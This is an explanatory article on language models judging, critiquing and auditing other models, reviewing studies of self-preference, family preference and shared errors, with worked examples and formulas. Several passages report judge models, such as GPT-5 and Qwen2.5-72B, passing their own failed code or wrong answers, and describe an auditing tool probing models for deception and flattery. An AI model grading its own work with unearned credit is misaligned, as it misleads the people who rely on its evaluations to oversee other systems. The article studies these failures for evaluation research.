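# Can one AI model diagnose another model's biases without projecting its own?

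## How one model judges another, and what counts as projection

Since about 2023, researchers and companies have widely used large language models to evaluate each other. One model grades another's answers, looks for errors in them, or questions the other model at length to find out how it behaves. The evaluator has preferences, beliefs and gaps in knowledge from its own training. So when it reports that another model is biased or wrong, it may be describing the other model or itself, and the verdict can read the same in both cases.

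People use models as judges mainly because they can evaluate many outputs at low cost. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) cites both advantages, along with consistency. Some outputs, such as long programs, are also slow and difficult for people to check.

### Judges, critics and auditors

A *judge* is a language model that scores or compares outputs, and the model it judges is the *target*. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) used nine models as judges. For example, a judge read a news article and another model's summary of it, then rated the summary's completeness on a five-point scale, using the same written criteria as the human raters.

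A *critic* reads another model's answer or reasoning and points out faults, or gives a corrected verdict. CriticGPT, the OpenAI model behind *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), writes comments on errors in computer code. It caught many more deliberately inserted bugs than human contractors did, although the contractors took a median of 50 minutes. The researchers add that these contractors do not represent the best that people can do. A critic can also take a shortcut called *re-answering*, in which it solves the task itself and reports every difference from its own solution as the other model's fault. Those reports are only as reliable as the critic's own solution.

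An *auditor* examines another model's behaviour as a whole, often by choosing its own questions. Petri, a tool Anthropic released in October 2025, works this way. A researcher writes a short instruction describing what to investigate, such as whether a model will deceive a user to reach a goal. The auditor plans a scenario, plays the user, invents the results of any software tools the target model calls, and can rewind the conversation to try a different approach. A separate judge model then scores the transcript for deception, flattery and other traits. Anthropic's first trial ran 111 such instructions on 14 models. Anthropic has since handed development to the nonprofit Meridian Labs, whose *Inspect Petri* comes with more than 170 ready-made instructions. An evaluator's biases can affect the result through both the auditor's choice of questions and the judge's reading of the replies.

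A judge can score a single answer (pointwise evaluation) or choose the better of two (pairwise evaluation). A score of 8 from a generous judge means less than an 8 from a strict one. Pairwise evaluation avoids this problem because generosity helps both answers equally. But it doesn't show whether the winner is a good answer, and it seems to make judges easier to sway with irrelevant features. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) gave answers features that judges favor but that have nothing to do with quality. Pairwise preferences flipped in about 35% of cases, compared with only 9% for absolute scores.

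### Bias needs a standard

In everyday speech, "bias" often means unfairness or a political leaning, but the narrower sense from measurement science is more useful here. JCGM's *International vocabulary of metrology* (2012), a common reference for scientists and engineers, defines an error as a measured value minus a reference value. Part of that error varies unpredictably across repeated measurements. The rest, called systematic error, stays constant or varies predictably, and bias is an estimate of it. A judge's bias is therefore its systematic departure from a stated standard, and it can't be estimated without one.

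Random scatter, unlike bias, can be detected without knowing the right answer. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein illustrate the difference with a shooting range in *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, an extract from their 2021 book. From behind a target, where the bull's-eye doesn't show, you can see whether the shots are spread out, but not whether a tight cluster is in the right place.

Consistency checks measure how much judges' verdicts vary, not whether they are correct. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), judges were 86% consistent with themselves over repeated trials and agreed with each other 76% of the time. Both figures could be the same if every judge erred in the same direction. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) states that every question about the judge itself requires either gold labels (verdicts treated as correct) or varied phrasings of the judge's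 instruction. Even varying the phrasing assumes a standard, which is that a verdict should not change when only the wording does.

An *external anchor* is a standard that comes from outside the models being compared. It may be an answer that someone has checked, a bias that researchers planted in the target, or a set of human ratings.

A judge model *projects* when its own preferences, beliefs or errors explain its verdict on the target. For example, a judge that favors long answers may call a short, complete answer incomplete, and one that has a date wrong may mark the right date as a mistake. Psychologists use "projection" more narrowly, for assuming that another person resembles oneself.

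Two forms of projection depend on which model wrote the text being judged. In *self-preference*, a judge favours its own output more than the output's quality warrants. A strong model may also rank its own answers first because they are better, though. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* treats that as legitimate and reserves the word "harmful" for cases where a judge favours its own incorrect answer. In *family preference*, a judge gives extra support to models from its own developer or lineage.

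A *shared error*, where judge and target make the same mistake, is harder to notice because the judge passes the answer and nobody sees a disagreement. How often this happens depends on *error correlation*, which is how much more often two models err on the same items than their error rates alone would predict. Two models that each get 20% of items wrong, independently, will both be wrong on 4% of them. If they are both wrong on 12%, the second model is a much weaker check on the first than its accuracy suggests.

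### The parts of a score

A simple model of a score keeps these influences apart. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, write the average support that judge *j* gives to target *t* as a sum of four terms:

$$s_{jt} = \mu + a_j + b_t + \gamma_{jt}$$

Here μ is the average score over all judges and targets. The judge's general leniency is *a*, which is negative for a strict judge. The target's apparent quality is *b*, how far above or below average the judges as a group place it. Finally, γ is whatever this judge adds for this particular target, including any self-preference or family preference. A single score also contains random scatter, which can be reduced by averaging the judge's scores over repeated runs.

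Research on how people see one another uses the same sum. The social relations model, set out in *Maximum likelihood estimation of a social relations structural equation model*, treats one person's liking for another as the sum of an average, how much the first person likes people in general, how much everybody likes the second person, and a remainder specific to the pair. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) applies a related formula from exam research to human and model raters of summaries. That formula has separate terms for the summary's quality, the rater's severity and the difficulty of the criterion, but none for the pairing of rater and summary. One rater's tendency to favor one summary would therefore end up in the residuals, the part of the ratings that the formula leaves unexplained.

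In a hypothetical example, two texts each deserve 50 points, and three judges all score both texts 10 points too high. Judge 1 adds another 5 points to text A, which comes from a model in Judge 1's own family.

| | Text A (judge 1's family) | Text B |
|---|---|---|
| Deserved | 50 | 50 |
| Judge 1 | 65 | 60 |
| Judge 2 | 60 | 60 |
| Judge 3 | 60 | 60 |

A researcher can find the 5 points from the judges' marks alone. Judge 1 scores text A 5 points above text B, while the other judges score them equally. Subtracting the other judges' gap from judge 1's gap removes anything judge 1 gives to every text and anything every judge gives to text A.

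The six marks from this one pair of texts show a disagreement of 5 points, but not which judges are wrong. The marks would be the same if text A deserved 55 and judges 2 and 3 each took 5 points off it. Family preference becomes the more likely explanation if, over many texts, judge after judge gives its own family higher marks than the other judges do, as Awuni and colleagues found with four families of models.

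The marks alone cannot reveal the 10 points of generosity that all the judges share. Suppose instead that both texts deserve 60 and that the only generosity is judge 1's 5 points for text A. The marks are again 65, 60 and 60 for text A and 60, 60 and 60 for text B. Because both situations produce identical marks, no calculation on the marks can distinguish shared generosity from quality, and adding a hundred judges with the same generosity would not help. Detecting it requires an external anchor, such as a trusted human mark of 50 for one of the texts.

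In this example the 10 does little harm to the ranking because both texts receive it, but it would distort the ranking if only one did. If text B is longer and all three judges add 10 points for length, text B wins unanimously over an equally good text. It would also win if the judges chose between the two texts instead of scoring them. A similar problem arises in political scoring when the judges share a neutral point that is off centre.

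When one model judges another, its verdict can reflect a bias peculiar to that judge or one that all the judges share. Researchers can check for the first by having different judges assess the same text. Checking for a shared bias requires a reference point that doesn't depend on the judges.

### When all the judges lean the same way

*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compares model judges with human markers on essays from ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, which is scored from 0 to 1000. The most lenient judge averaged 30 points above the human marks and the strictest 189 below. Without the human marks, a researcher could still have seen that these two judges were 219 points apart, but not that every judge but one was stricter than the human markers. A rank correlation between judge and human marks would not show this either, because lowering every mark by 189 points leaves the order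 of the essays unchanged. The gap also varied with essay quality. On average, the judges marked the weakest fifth of essays 62 points above the human marks and the strongest fifth 216 below. The study treats those two figures as upper bounds, since sorting essays by a noisy human mark exaggerates such a pattern.

Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, had people and three model judges rate how verbose other models' replies were. The judges came from three different companies, and none rated its own company's models. Their combined ratings correlated with word count at .87, compared with .44 for the human ratings. Contreras interprets this as the judges following surface length, a problem that can't be detected by checking whether they agree with one another. The difference is probably smaller than it looks, because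 the human ratings were noisy. Their reliability was .31, where 1 is perfect, and the usual correction (dividing the correlation by the square root of the reliability) raises .44 to about .79.

*VoirDire* (2026) points out that combining several judges' verdicts can reduce individual noise but does not necessarily eliminate bias the judges share. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) goes further, arguing that averages and majority votes can amplify shared mistakes.

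Zhao and colleagues also offer what looks like a counterexample to the argument from the toy marks: a method that separates quality from shared biases without correct answers. It examines how the judges' scores rise and fall together over many texts and extracts the common factors behind them. The scores don't show which factor is quality, so the method assumes it is the strongest one. Where that is doubtful, the researchers suggest using a small set of human-rated examples, or a rule that picks the factor spread most evenly across the judges. The method cut error by up to 26.8% over 12 public benchmarks, so the assumption must often be about right. But it fails if the strongest factor is a shared preference for length. The method also cannot detect a flat 10 points added to every text, because a constant does not vary.

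*VoirDire* alters texts in a controlled way, records how far each judge's score moves, and then discounts later scores in the directions of those movements. This can catch a bias that all the judges share, if the alterations did not change the texts' quality. Someone has to decide that they didn't, and that decision is the standard for what counts as bias.

Comparison has the same limit when researchers compare targets instead of judges. Arbabi and Kerschbaum (2026), in *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models*, put 100 questions on topics sensitive in China to eight models and measured how far each model's replies departed from the rest. DeepSeek-R1 stood out when they used it through its developer's service, but the version hosted by Amazon did not. That is good evidence of something peculiar to one deployment. But the comparison can't detect an attitude that all eight models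 share, because it would not register as a deviation. Arbabi and Kerschbaum also point out that most of their comparison models were Western and that a different set could have given a different result.

The most common way to avoid projection is to use human ratings, but human raters have biases too. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) notes that a gap between people and model judges may come from a bias in the models, a bias in the people, or a difference where neither is at fault. Adjusting a model judge to match human ratings therefore corrects it only relative to human preference, which may not be the standard someone wants.

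People also have to make their ratings without a model's help. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), people who worked alone found something to criticise in 54% of model-written answers and gave an average rating of 5.6. People who saw a model's critiques found something to criticise in 78% and gave an average rating of 4.9. The second group may well have been more accurate, but its ratings can't serve as an independent check on the model that wrote the critiques.

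## Measuring whether a judge favours its own answers

The simplest test for self-preference is to show a judge two unlabelled answers, one its own, and count how often it picks its own. Early studies, including Panickssery, Bowman and Feng's *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), relied on win rates of this kind. But a strong model's answers may win because they are better, and a win rate doesn't distinguish that from favouritism.

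Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, put the confusion into a formula. The probability that a judge prefers its own answer is

$$P(\text{own answer wins}) = \sigma(\delta + b)$$

Here δ is how much better the judge's own answer really is, *b* is the undeserved credit the judge gives it, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability (σ(0) is one half). A high win rate can come from a large δ or a large *b*, so measuring *b* requires a separate estimate of quality. Researchers have tried several such estimates.

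### Questions with checkable answers

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* measures self-preference on tasks where a program can check the answer: 500 mathematics problems (MATH500), 1,000 multiple-choice knowledge questions (MMLU) and short programming exercises. Eleven judges from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families each compared their own answers with those of the same seven opponents, which ranged from a one-billion-parameter Llama model to GPT-4o. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and contradictory verdicts counted as a tie. The important pairs are those in which exactly one answer was right.

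Most of the self-preference was justified. When Qwen2.5-72B chose its own mathematics answer from such a pair, it was correct about 97% of the time. Models that solved more of the tasks also judged more accurately, with correlations between .71 and .90.

The results look much worse for the pairs in which the judge was wrong and its opponent was right. Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer in 86% of those pairs in mathematics and 73% in general knowledge. The much weaker Llama-3.1-8B did so in 30% and 48%. Stronger models made fewer mistakes, but when they were wrong on mathematics and knowledge questions, they tended to choose their own answers anyway.

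The 86% figure is less reliable than it looks. It is an average over seven opponents, each weighted equally, however few pairs it contributed. The rate was 100% against five opponents, but 53% against GPT-4o and 50% against Mistral-Small. The spread was even wider on the knowledge questions, where Qwen2.5-72B kept its wrong answer 21% of the time when GPT-4o had the right one, and 100% of the time when the one-billion-parameter Llama did. A preference for its own text wouldn't obviously produce such a gap. The judge may instead be responding to how convincing the other answer is, since a tiny model that picks the right option may well explain it badly.

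### Outside judges as a measure of quality

Much of what judges assess has no answer key. For open-ended work, Chen and colleagues used three outside models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-1.5-Flash and DeepSeek-V3) to estimate quality. They took the win rate a judge gave its own answers and subtracted the win rate the outside models gave those answers. They used 500 items each from AlpacaEval (a collection of general user requests), a German-to-English translation test and TruthfulQA, which tests whether answers are truthful.

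The subtraction can change the conclusion. On AlpacaEval, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own answers a win rate of 52.3% against Llama-3.1-70B's, while Llama-3.1-70B gave Qwen's answers 50.0%. The outside judges gave them 54.5%, so Qwen, if anything, underrated its own answers, even though comparing only the two models' verdicts would suggest mild favouritism.

Chen and colleagues also found that the bias was smaller in larger models. When Qwen2.5 models of different sizes judged their own answers against Llama-3.1-70B's, the half-billion-parameter version had a bias of 41.7 points and the 14-billion-parameter version had a bias of 2.1. They concluded that people should use larger models as judges.

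But a judge can get a score like 41.7 without favouring itself. Suppose a tiny model's answers deserve to win 8.3% of the time, and the model judges by flipping a coin. It will pick its own answers 50% of the time. Subtracting 8.3 from 50 gives 41.7 points of self-preference, even though authorship played no part in any verdict. Any judge that can't tell good answers from bad will look self-preferring if its own answers are bad.

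The outside judges can also only partly replace an external anchor. In a check on 100 requests, they agreed with human annotators about the better answer 74% of the time. Both groups favoured the same model, at rates of 66% and 63%, so random choices at those rates would have agreed about 54% of the time. The check also compared a 70-billion-parameter Llama with an 8-billion-parameter version, which is probably easier to judge than most comparisons.

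### Pairs of equal quality

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tried to compare only answers of equal quality. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 20 other models' answers to 100 requests on a ten-point scale, for about $78. The researchers treated two answers as equally good if their average scores were within a quarter of a point. Each model then compared its own answers with equally good ones, in both orders, and a win counted only if it picked its own answer both times.

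The researchers subtracted a baseline from this win rate. To measure the baseline, they gave the same judge pairs of equally good answers by other models, designated one answer in each pair in advance, and recorded how often the judge chose it both times. LongCat-Flash-Chat, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own answers 74.1% of the time against a baseline of 43.4%, a bias of 30.7 points. At the other extreme, Claude Sonnet 4.5 preferred other models' answers, choosing its own 19.3% of the time against a baseline of 42.2%.

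Of the 20 models, eight significantly favoured themselves, nine significantly favoured others, and three did neither. But seven of the 20 failed a basic competence test, which required picking the clearly better answer in at least 80 of 100 easy pairs, so their bias figures mean little. Llama-3.2-3B, for example, had a bias of almost exactly zero because it nearly always changed its verdict when the order of the answers was swapped. Of the 13 models that passed, six favoured themselves by more than 8 points, four favoured others by more than 8, and three fell in between.

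The baseline that Yang and colleagues define can't cancel a judge's general preferences, such as a preference for long answers, though they intend it to. It includes every pair of outside answers twice, once with each answer as the designated one. If the judge is consistent about a pair, exactly one of the two entries is a hit, whichever answer the judge preferred. The baseline is therefore half the share of pairs on which the judge is consistent, so LongCat's 43.4% means that it was consistent on about 87% of them. Subtracting the baseline corrects for judges whose choices change with the order of the answers, but a judge that prefers long answers and also writes them will still appear to favour itself.

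The method also depends heavily on the two scoring models. They differed by an average of 0.54 points on the same answer, over twice the margin for calling two answers equal, so many "equal" pairs probably weren't equal. Errors the two models share would matter more than random ones. If GPT-5 and Gemini both underrate LongCat's style, LongCat's accurate scores for its own answers will look inflated, and if both overrate Claude's, Claude's accurate scores for its own will look too low. The pairs have some human support, since three experts grouped answers by quality and their groupings matched the automatic classification for 79.8% of pairs in a deliberately difficult sample.

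### Unearned credit and unrecognised merit

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, deal with the coin-flip problem directly. They begin by splitting the bias into two parts. Let Acc be the share of comparisons that the judge's own answer deserves to win. Let LSP ("legitimate self-preference") be the average probability the judge gives its own answer when that answer deserves to win, and ILSP ("illegitimate self-preference") the average probability when it deserves to lose. The judge's overall support for itself is

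$$\text{SP} = \text{Acc}\cdot\text{LSP} + (1-\text{Acc})\cdot\text{ILSP}$$

Subtracting Acc, which is the support it deserves, gives

$$\text{Bias} = \underbrace{(1-\text{Acc})\cdot\text{ILSP}}_{\text{unearned credit}} - \underbrace{\text{Acc}\cdot(1-\text{LSP})}_{\text{unrecognised merit}}$$

Unearned credit and unrecognised merit can cancel out. Suppose a hypothetical judge's own answer is better in 90% of comparisons, and the judge gives that answer a 95% chance when it is better and a 50% chance when it is worse. Its unearned credit is 0.1 × 0.5, or 5 points, and its unrecognised merit is 0.9 × 0.05, or 4.5 points. The overall bias is only half a point, so the judge looks almost perfectly fair even though it gives its own answer an even chance when that answer is worse. Qwen2.5-72B's modest 52.3% could hide the same problem.

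Roytburg and colleagues therefore concentrate on ILSP. But a high ILSP isn't by itself evidence of self-preference, because it is measured only on problems where the judge has already done badly. A model that couldn't solve a problem will often fail to recognise a correct solution, whoever wrote the wrong one.

### Replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's

Their control works like this. Take a question on which the judge's answer loses to a reference model's answer. Find another model whose answer to that question also loses to the same reference answer. Ask the judge to compare this stand-in with the reference answer, then subtract:

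$$\Delta = s_J(\text{own answer vs reference}) - s_J(\text{stand-in vs reference})$$

where *s* is the probability the judge gives to the losing answer, averaged over both orders. The question and the reference answer are the same in both comparisons, so the difficulty is roughly the same too. Only the author of the losing answer has changed. If several stand-ins are available, the researchers average over them. A judge that is merely confused will support both losing answers equally, and Δ will be about zero.

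Roytburg and colleagues applied this to four earlier studies, including those by the two Chen teams, with 16 models and nine datasets. These are some of their results for AlpacaEval, in percentage points. The stand-in column is calculated from the other two.

| Judge | Support for own losing answer | Support for stand-in | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 49.8 | 50.0 | −0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.6 | 32.7 | 4.9 |
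| Qwen2.5-32B | 22.3 | 10.4 | 11.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 43.5 | 20.6 | 22.9 |

Qwen2.5-7B's apparent self-preference falls from 37.6 to 4.9 points because it supported other models' losing answers almost as much as its own. Gemma-2-9B's falls from 43.5 to 22.9 points, so about half of its support for its own losing answers depended on having written them. The smallest Qwen model supported its own and other models' losing answers about 50% of the time, as a judge flipping a coin would.

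The control also reverses the finding about size. Without the control, support for losing answers falls as the Qwen models grow, which fits Chen and colleagues' advice to use larger judges. With it, the bias is about zero or slightly negative in the three smallest models, then rises to 4.9, 9.2 and 11.9 points in the 7-, 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions. Roytburg and colleagues used the answers and preference data that Chen and colleagues had released, so different data can't explain the reversal. Larger judges were better at rejecting bad answers in general, but a larger share of the support they still gave to losing answers was specific to their own answers.

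### How much self-preference survives

Roytburg and colleagues summarize their results inconsistently. In the abstract, they write that 51% of earlier findings remain statistically significant after the control, and they seem to mean that these findings account for 89.6% of the total self-preference. In the introduction and conclusion, they write that the control removes 89.6% of it.

The paper's main table supports the introduction. Self-preference remains significant in 28 of the 54 combinations of judge and dataset (52%). The 89.6% is the average relative fall across the 50 combinations that don't involve news summaries. Some judges' self-preference went below zero, which counts as a fall of more than 100% and pulls the average up. In the 28 combinations that remain significant, the control removes about 75% of the apparent self-preference on average. The introduction gives the share of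 experiments with no bias or a negative one as 44%, but in the table it is 21 of 54, or 39%.

The remaining bias is concentrated in certain models. On the knowledge questions, Llama-3.3-70B kept 23.3 points of bias and Qwen2.5-72B kept 19.3. Qwen2.5-72B also kept 20.0 points in mathematics, but that figure is based on only 20 wrong answers. Most of the other judges had no significant bias in mathematics.

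The control's main weakness is that two answers that both lose to the same reference may not be equally bad. GPT-4 supported its own losing news summaries about 18 to 23 points less than the stand-in summaries from Llama-3.1-405B, DeepSeek-V3 and Hermes-3-405B, which may simply have been better. But across the datasets, judges and their stand-in models had similar overall success rates (a correlation of .85), so large mismatches are probably not typical.

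Wrong answers can also differ in what they claim. Suppose the right option is A, the judge chose B and the stand-in chose C. If the judge re-answers the question while grading and gets B again, it will favour any response that ends in B, whichever model wrote it, and the control would count this as self-preference.

Roytburg and colleagues checked for this by using only stand-ins that gave the same wrong answer as the judge. Averaged over mathematics, knowledge and code, Qwen2.5-72B's bias fell from 12.8 points to 7.9, Qwen2.5-32B's stayed at about 12, and Llama-3.3-70B's rose from 4.4 to 13.5. A mistaken belief about the answer therefore doesn't fully explain the bias in these three judges. But these figures are only a rough guide to an individual model, because the choice of stand-ins can triple them.

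### Yes-or-no criteria

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, make a similar comparison with newer models and a different kind of judging. Each of their 12 judges checks one output at a time against a specific criterion, such as containing no commas or passing a particular software test. A program supplies the correct verdict. The researchers measure how often each judge marks a failed criterion as met, then divide the judge's rate for its own outputs by its average rate for unrelated models' outputs. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

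Some judges favoured their own answers even on these narrow, factual questions. When code had failed a test, GPT-5 wrongly passed its own code 20 times as often as it passed code from unrelated models. The ratio was 6 for OpenAI's open-weight GPT-oss-120B, 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and close to 1 for several Gemma and Qwen models. On instructions like the one about commas, 11 of the 12 judges had ratios above 1, but only two of those results were statistically significant.

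GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge of code, with 97% of its verdicts correct. This accuracy is compatible with a ratio of 20. An error rate can't exceed 100%, so GPT-5 must have wrongly passed unrelated models' failures at most 5% of the time. The ratio is so large partly because that error rate is so low.

GPT-5's own mistakes may also be harder to catch. To test this, Pombal and colleagues grouped the programs by how accurately all 12 judges had assessed them. GPT-5's ratio was still about 14 in the two hardest groups. It fell to 7 in the next group and to zero in the easiest, although the strongest models had few failures to judge in that last group. A majority vote of five judges from different developers, including GPT-5, wrongly passed GPT-5's failures 4.2 times as often as those of unrelated models. Mistakes that are harder to catch therefore seem to explain some of the ratio of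 20, but probably not most of it.

None of this requires GPT-5 to recognise or like its own work. A model that misreads a programming problem will write a program that solves the wrong problem, and if it misreads the problem the same way when judging, it will approve that program. This is still projection, and it distorts the score in the same way, but hiding the author's identity wouldn't fix it.

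Another test used HealthBench, a collection of medical conversations with 48,562 criteria written by people. Many of the criteria are matters of opinion that a program can't settle, so the standard was a majority vote of five large models. With each judge's general leniency accounted for, GPT-5 overscored itself by 4.6 points out of 100 and the small Gemma 3 4B by 10.9. The two Llama 4 models showed no clear bias towards themselves. Self-preference was stronger for criteria about communication or referring people to emergency care than for criteria about accuracy.

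The GPT-5 figure may be too low, because one of the five voters was GPT-oss-120B, from the same developer. When the researchers left that model out of the vote, GPT-5's ratio on HealthBench rose from 1.54 to 1.67. Comparing GPT-5 only with other high-scoring models lowered the ratio to 1.38.

On the instruction-following tasks, Pombal and colleagues found much more self-preference when judges chose between two outputs than when they scored outputs or checked criteria one at a time. They attribute this to judges identifying their own output more easily in a direct comparison.

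The most recent judges in these five studies, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from 2025, and newer models may behave differently.

### Whether reasoning first reduces the bias

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* reports that having a judge reason step by step before giving a verdict can reduce its bias towards its own wrong answers. On mathematics, this cut the rate at which Qwen2.5-7B chose its own wrong answer over a right one from 56.9% to 19.3%. The effect was often smaller in other cases. For Llama-3.3-70B on knowledge questions, the rate fell only from 73.4% to 68.5%.

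These raw rates combine self-preference with inability to judge, so reasoning could lower them just by making the judge more accurate. Roytburg and colleagues repeated the test with their control and found only limited evidence that reasoning reduces self-preference. The table shows the bias left after subtracting support for the stand-ins, in percentage points.

| Judge | Maths: direct | Maths: reasoning | Knowledge: direct | Knowledge: reasoning | Code: direct | Code: reasoning |
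|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −4.7 | −7.3 | 0.3 | −12.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −3.8 | 4.4 | 23.3 | 9.7 | 9.0 | 4.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.4 | 18.9 | 10.3 | −4.8 | 6.6 | 0.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | −2.8 | 18.4 | 12.9 | 10.3 | 6.9 | 2.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 12.4 | 8.3 | 17.1 | 10.3 | 0.5 | 2.3 |

These numbers are more favourable to reasoning than the researchers' description. They report a rise in self-preference on the knowledge questions, and the raw rate did go up for four of the five judges. But the controlled figure fell for all five, and on code it fell for four of the five. Mathematics was the exception. The bias rose in three judges, and in Qwen2.5-14B it went from slightly negative to 18.4 points. The direct and reasoning results aren't directly comparable, though, because the direct results rest on far fewer wrong answers (28 against 122 for Qwen2.5-14B in mathematics).

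Other studies found weaker evidence that reasoning reduces self-preference. Chen and colleagues compared three models built on the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen base. The ordinary version had a bias of 2.6 points, while the two versions trained to reason at length had biases of 4.8 and 0.6. Pombal and colleagues varied how much GPT-5 reasoned before checking whether outputs followed instructions. Its self-preference ratio was 1.71 at low effort, 1.48 at medium and 1.60 at high, with wide margins of error. Claude Sonnet 4.5's ratio rose from 0.98 at its default setting to about 1.6 at all three effort levels, while its accuracy improved from 84% to 92%. The ratio can rise even when a judge makes fewer mistakes about its own work, if its mistakes about other models' work fall faster.

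Yang and colleagues likewise found that asking the judge to reason first sometimes made self-preference slightly worse. They had more success asking it to pick the better answer separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, with the majority of those five choices deciding the winner. This reduced the bias by an average of 31.5% in four strongly self-preferring models, and by 69.9% in LongCat-Flash-Chat.

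## Why familiar text gets higher marks

The self-preference that remains after controls for quality could arise in at least three ways. The judge may recognise its own text and favour it for that reason. It may favour any text that it finds easy to predict, which would usually include its own. Or it may work through the question again while judging, repeat its earlier mistake, and so accept the answer that contains it.

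All three could affect the same verdict, but they predict different results when researchers change what the judge sees. The table starts from a wrong answer that the judge wrote and gives the predicted change in the judge's support.

| Change | Recognition | Predictability | Repeated reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the judge that it wrote the answer | Rises | Same | Same |
| Reword the answer but keep its claims | Falls | Falls | Same |
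| Substitute another model's answer, equally predictable but with a different mistake | Falls | Same | Falls |

### Whether models recognise their own text

In 2024, Panickssery and colleagues tested the recognition explanation on news summaries. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 model summarise articles from two collections, then gave each model pairs of summaries, one its own and one by another model or a person. In one test the model had to identify its own summary, and in another it had to choose the better one. GPT-4 identified its own summary 73.5% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing.

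The researchers then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to identify their own summaries, using 500 articles, and both reached over 90% accuracy. A trained model's preference for its own summaries rose almost linearly with its ability to recognise them. Models trained on unrelated tasks, such as picking the longer summary, showed the same relationship.

Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't prove that recognition causes self-preference. After training on hundreds of authorship questions whose right answer was the number of its own summary, a model might keep giving that number out of habit when asked about quality. The two kinds of question had almost the same form, and the model answered both with a "1" or a "2".

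The correlation could also arise because a model that can't tell which of two texts it wrote claims the better one. *Self-Generated Text Recognition* (St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues, 2026) found strong signs of this in 21 models. The models were good at identifying their own text when the alternative came from a much weaker model, but did worse than chance when it came from a much stronger one. When the researchers asked about authorship and quality in nearly identical words, models that more often claimed their own text also more often preferred it.

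But quality didn't explain everything. St. Amand and colleagues estimated how well each model would recognise its own text against an opponent that people rated equally highly. With pairs of texts, 21 of 23 model configurations scored above 50%, 17 of them clearly so. Many models therefore seem somewhat able to recognise their own text, but less so than their raw scores suggest.

Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thyself?*, got a much more negative result with a harder test. Ten models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, read one text at a time and chose its author from a list of all ten. They were right between 10% and 11% of the time, about the same as random guessing. For texts of about 500 words, 97.7% of their answers named GPT or Claude models, which had written 40% of the texts.

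Naming an author requires more than sensitivity to style. In one case GPT-5 ruled itself out as the author because, according to its written reasoning, GPT-5 "isn't released yet". A judge could therefore respond to features of its own writing without knowing which model it is. St. Amand and colleagues also found that models generally did worse with single texts than with pairs, which helps explain why earlier studies disagreed.

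St. Amand and colleagues then trained models to identify another model's text as their own. After GPT-OSS-20B was trained this way on a Qwen model's text, it ranked that model's answers an average of 1.14 places higher on AlpacaEval. A Qwen model trained the same way on GPT-OSS-120B's text ranked that model's answers 0.33 places higher. The researchers argue that a model's preference depends on which text it identifies as its own, since getting better at recognising style wouldn't by itself make it favour the other model's answers.

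But the training also rewarded the judge for picking Qwen's text, so a general habit of picking that text would have the same effect. The gains were largest when the training format was closest to ordinary judging, as we would expect from a habit. When Llama 3.1 8B learned to identify its own text, it usually ranked that text lower. These experiments show that training can link authorship and preference, but not that this link explains the bias of ordinary judges.

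### Text that is easy to predict

A language model writes by giving a probability to each possible next word (strictly, each token, which may be only part of a word). *Perplexity* measures how surprising a finished text is to a model. If the model gave the words that actually appear the probabilities $p_1, p_2, \ldots, p_n$, then

$$\text{perplexity} = \left(\frac{1}{p_1 \, p_2 \cdots p_n}\right)^{1/n}$$

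Suppose a model gives the three words in "the results improved" probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, and the cube root of 64 is 4, so the perplexity is 4. This means the model's average uncertainty was the same as in a choice among four equally likely words. If the last word were "burgeoned", with a probability of 1/64, the perplexity would be 8. A model's own text usually has low perplexity for that model, because the model wrote it by choosing words to which it gave high probabilities.

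Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared eight model judges with people on conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose between two models' answers. GPT-4 agreed with users 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other model's. That 52-point difference was the largest bias among the judges. It may be exaggerated, because users preferred GPT-4's answer in 88% of these pairs, and some of the remaining votes were probably mistakes or matters of taste that GPT-4 could reasonably disagree with.

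To test the predictability explanation, Wataoka and colleagues grouped pairs of answers by the difference in their perplexity. Four of six judges favoured the more predictable answer more strongly than people did. For most of the judges, the pattern was about the same whether or not one of the answers was the judge's own, as the explanation predicts.

The researchers couldn't test this explanation on GPT-4, the judge with the largest bias, because they couldn't obtain its perplexities. Oasst-pythia-12b, one of the four judges that favored predictable text unusually strongly, slightly underrated its own answers, so favoring predictable text doesn't always produce self-preference. Predictable answers may also differ from others in length or tone, and the judges may have been reacting to those differences.

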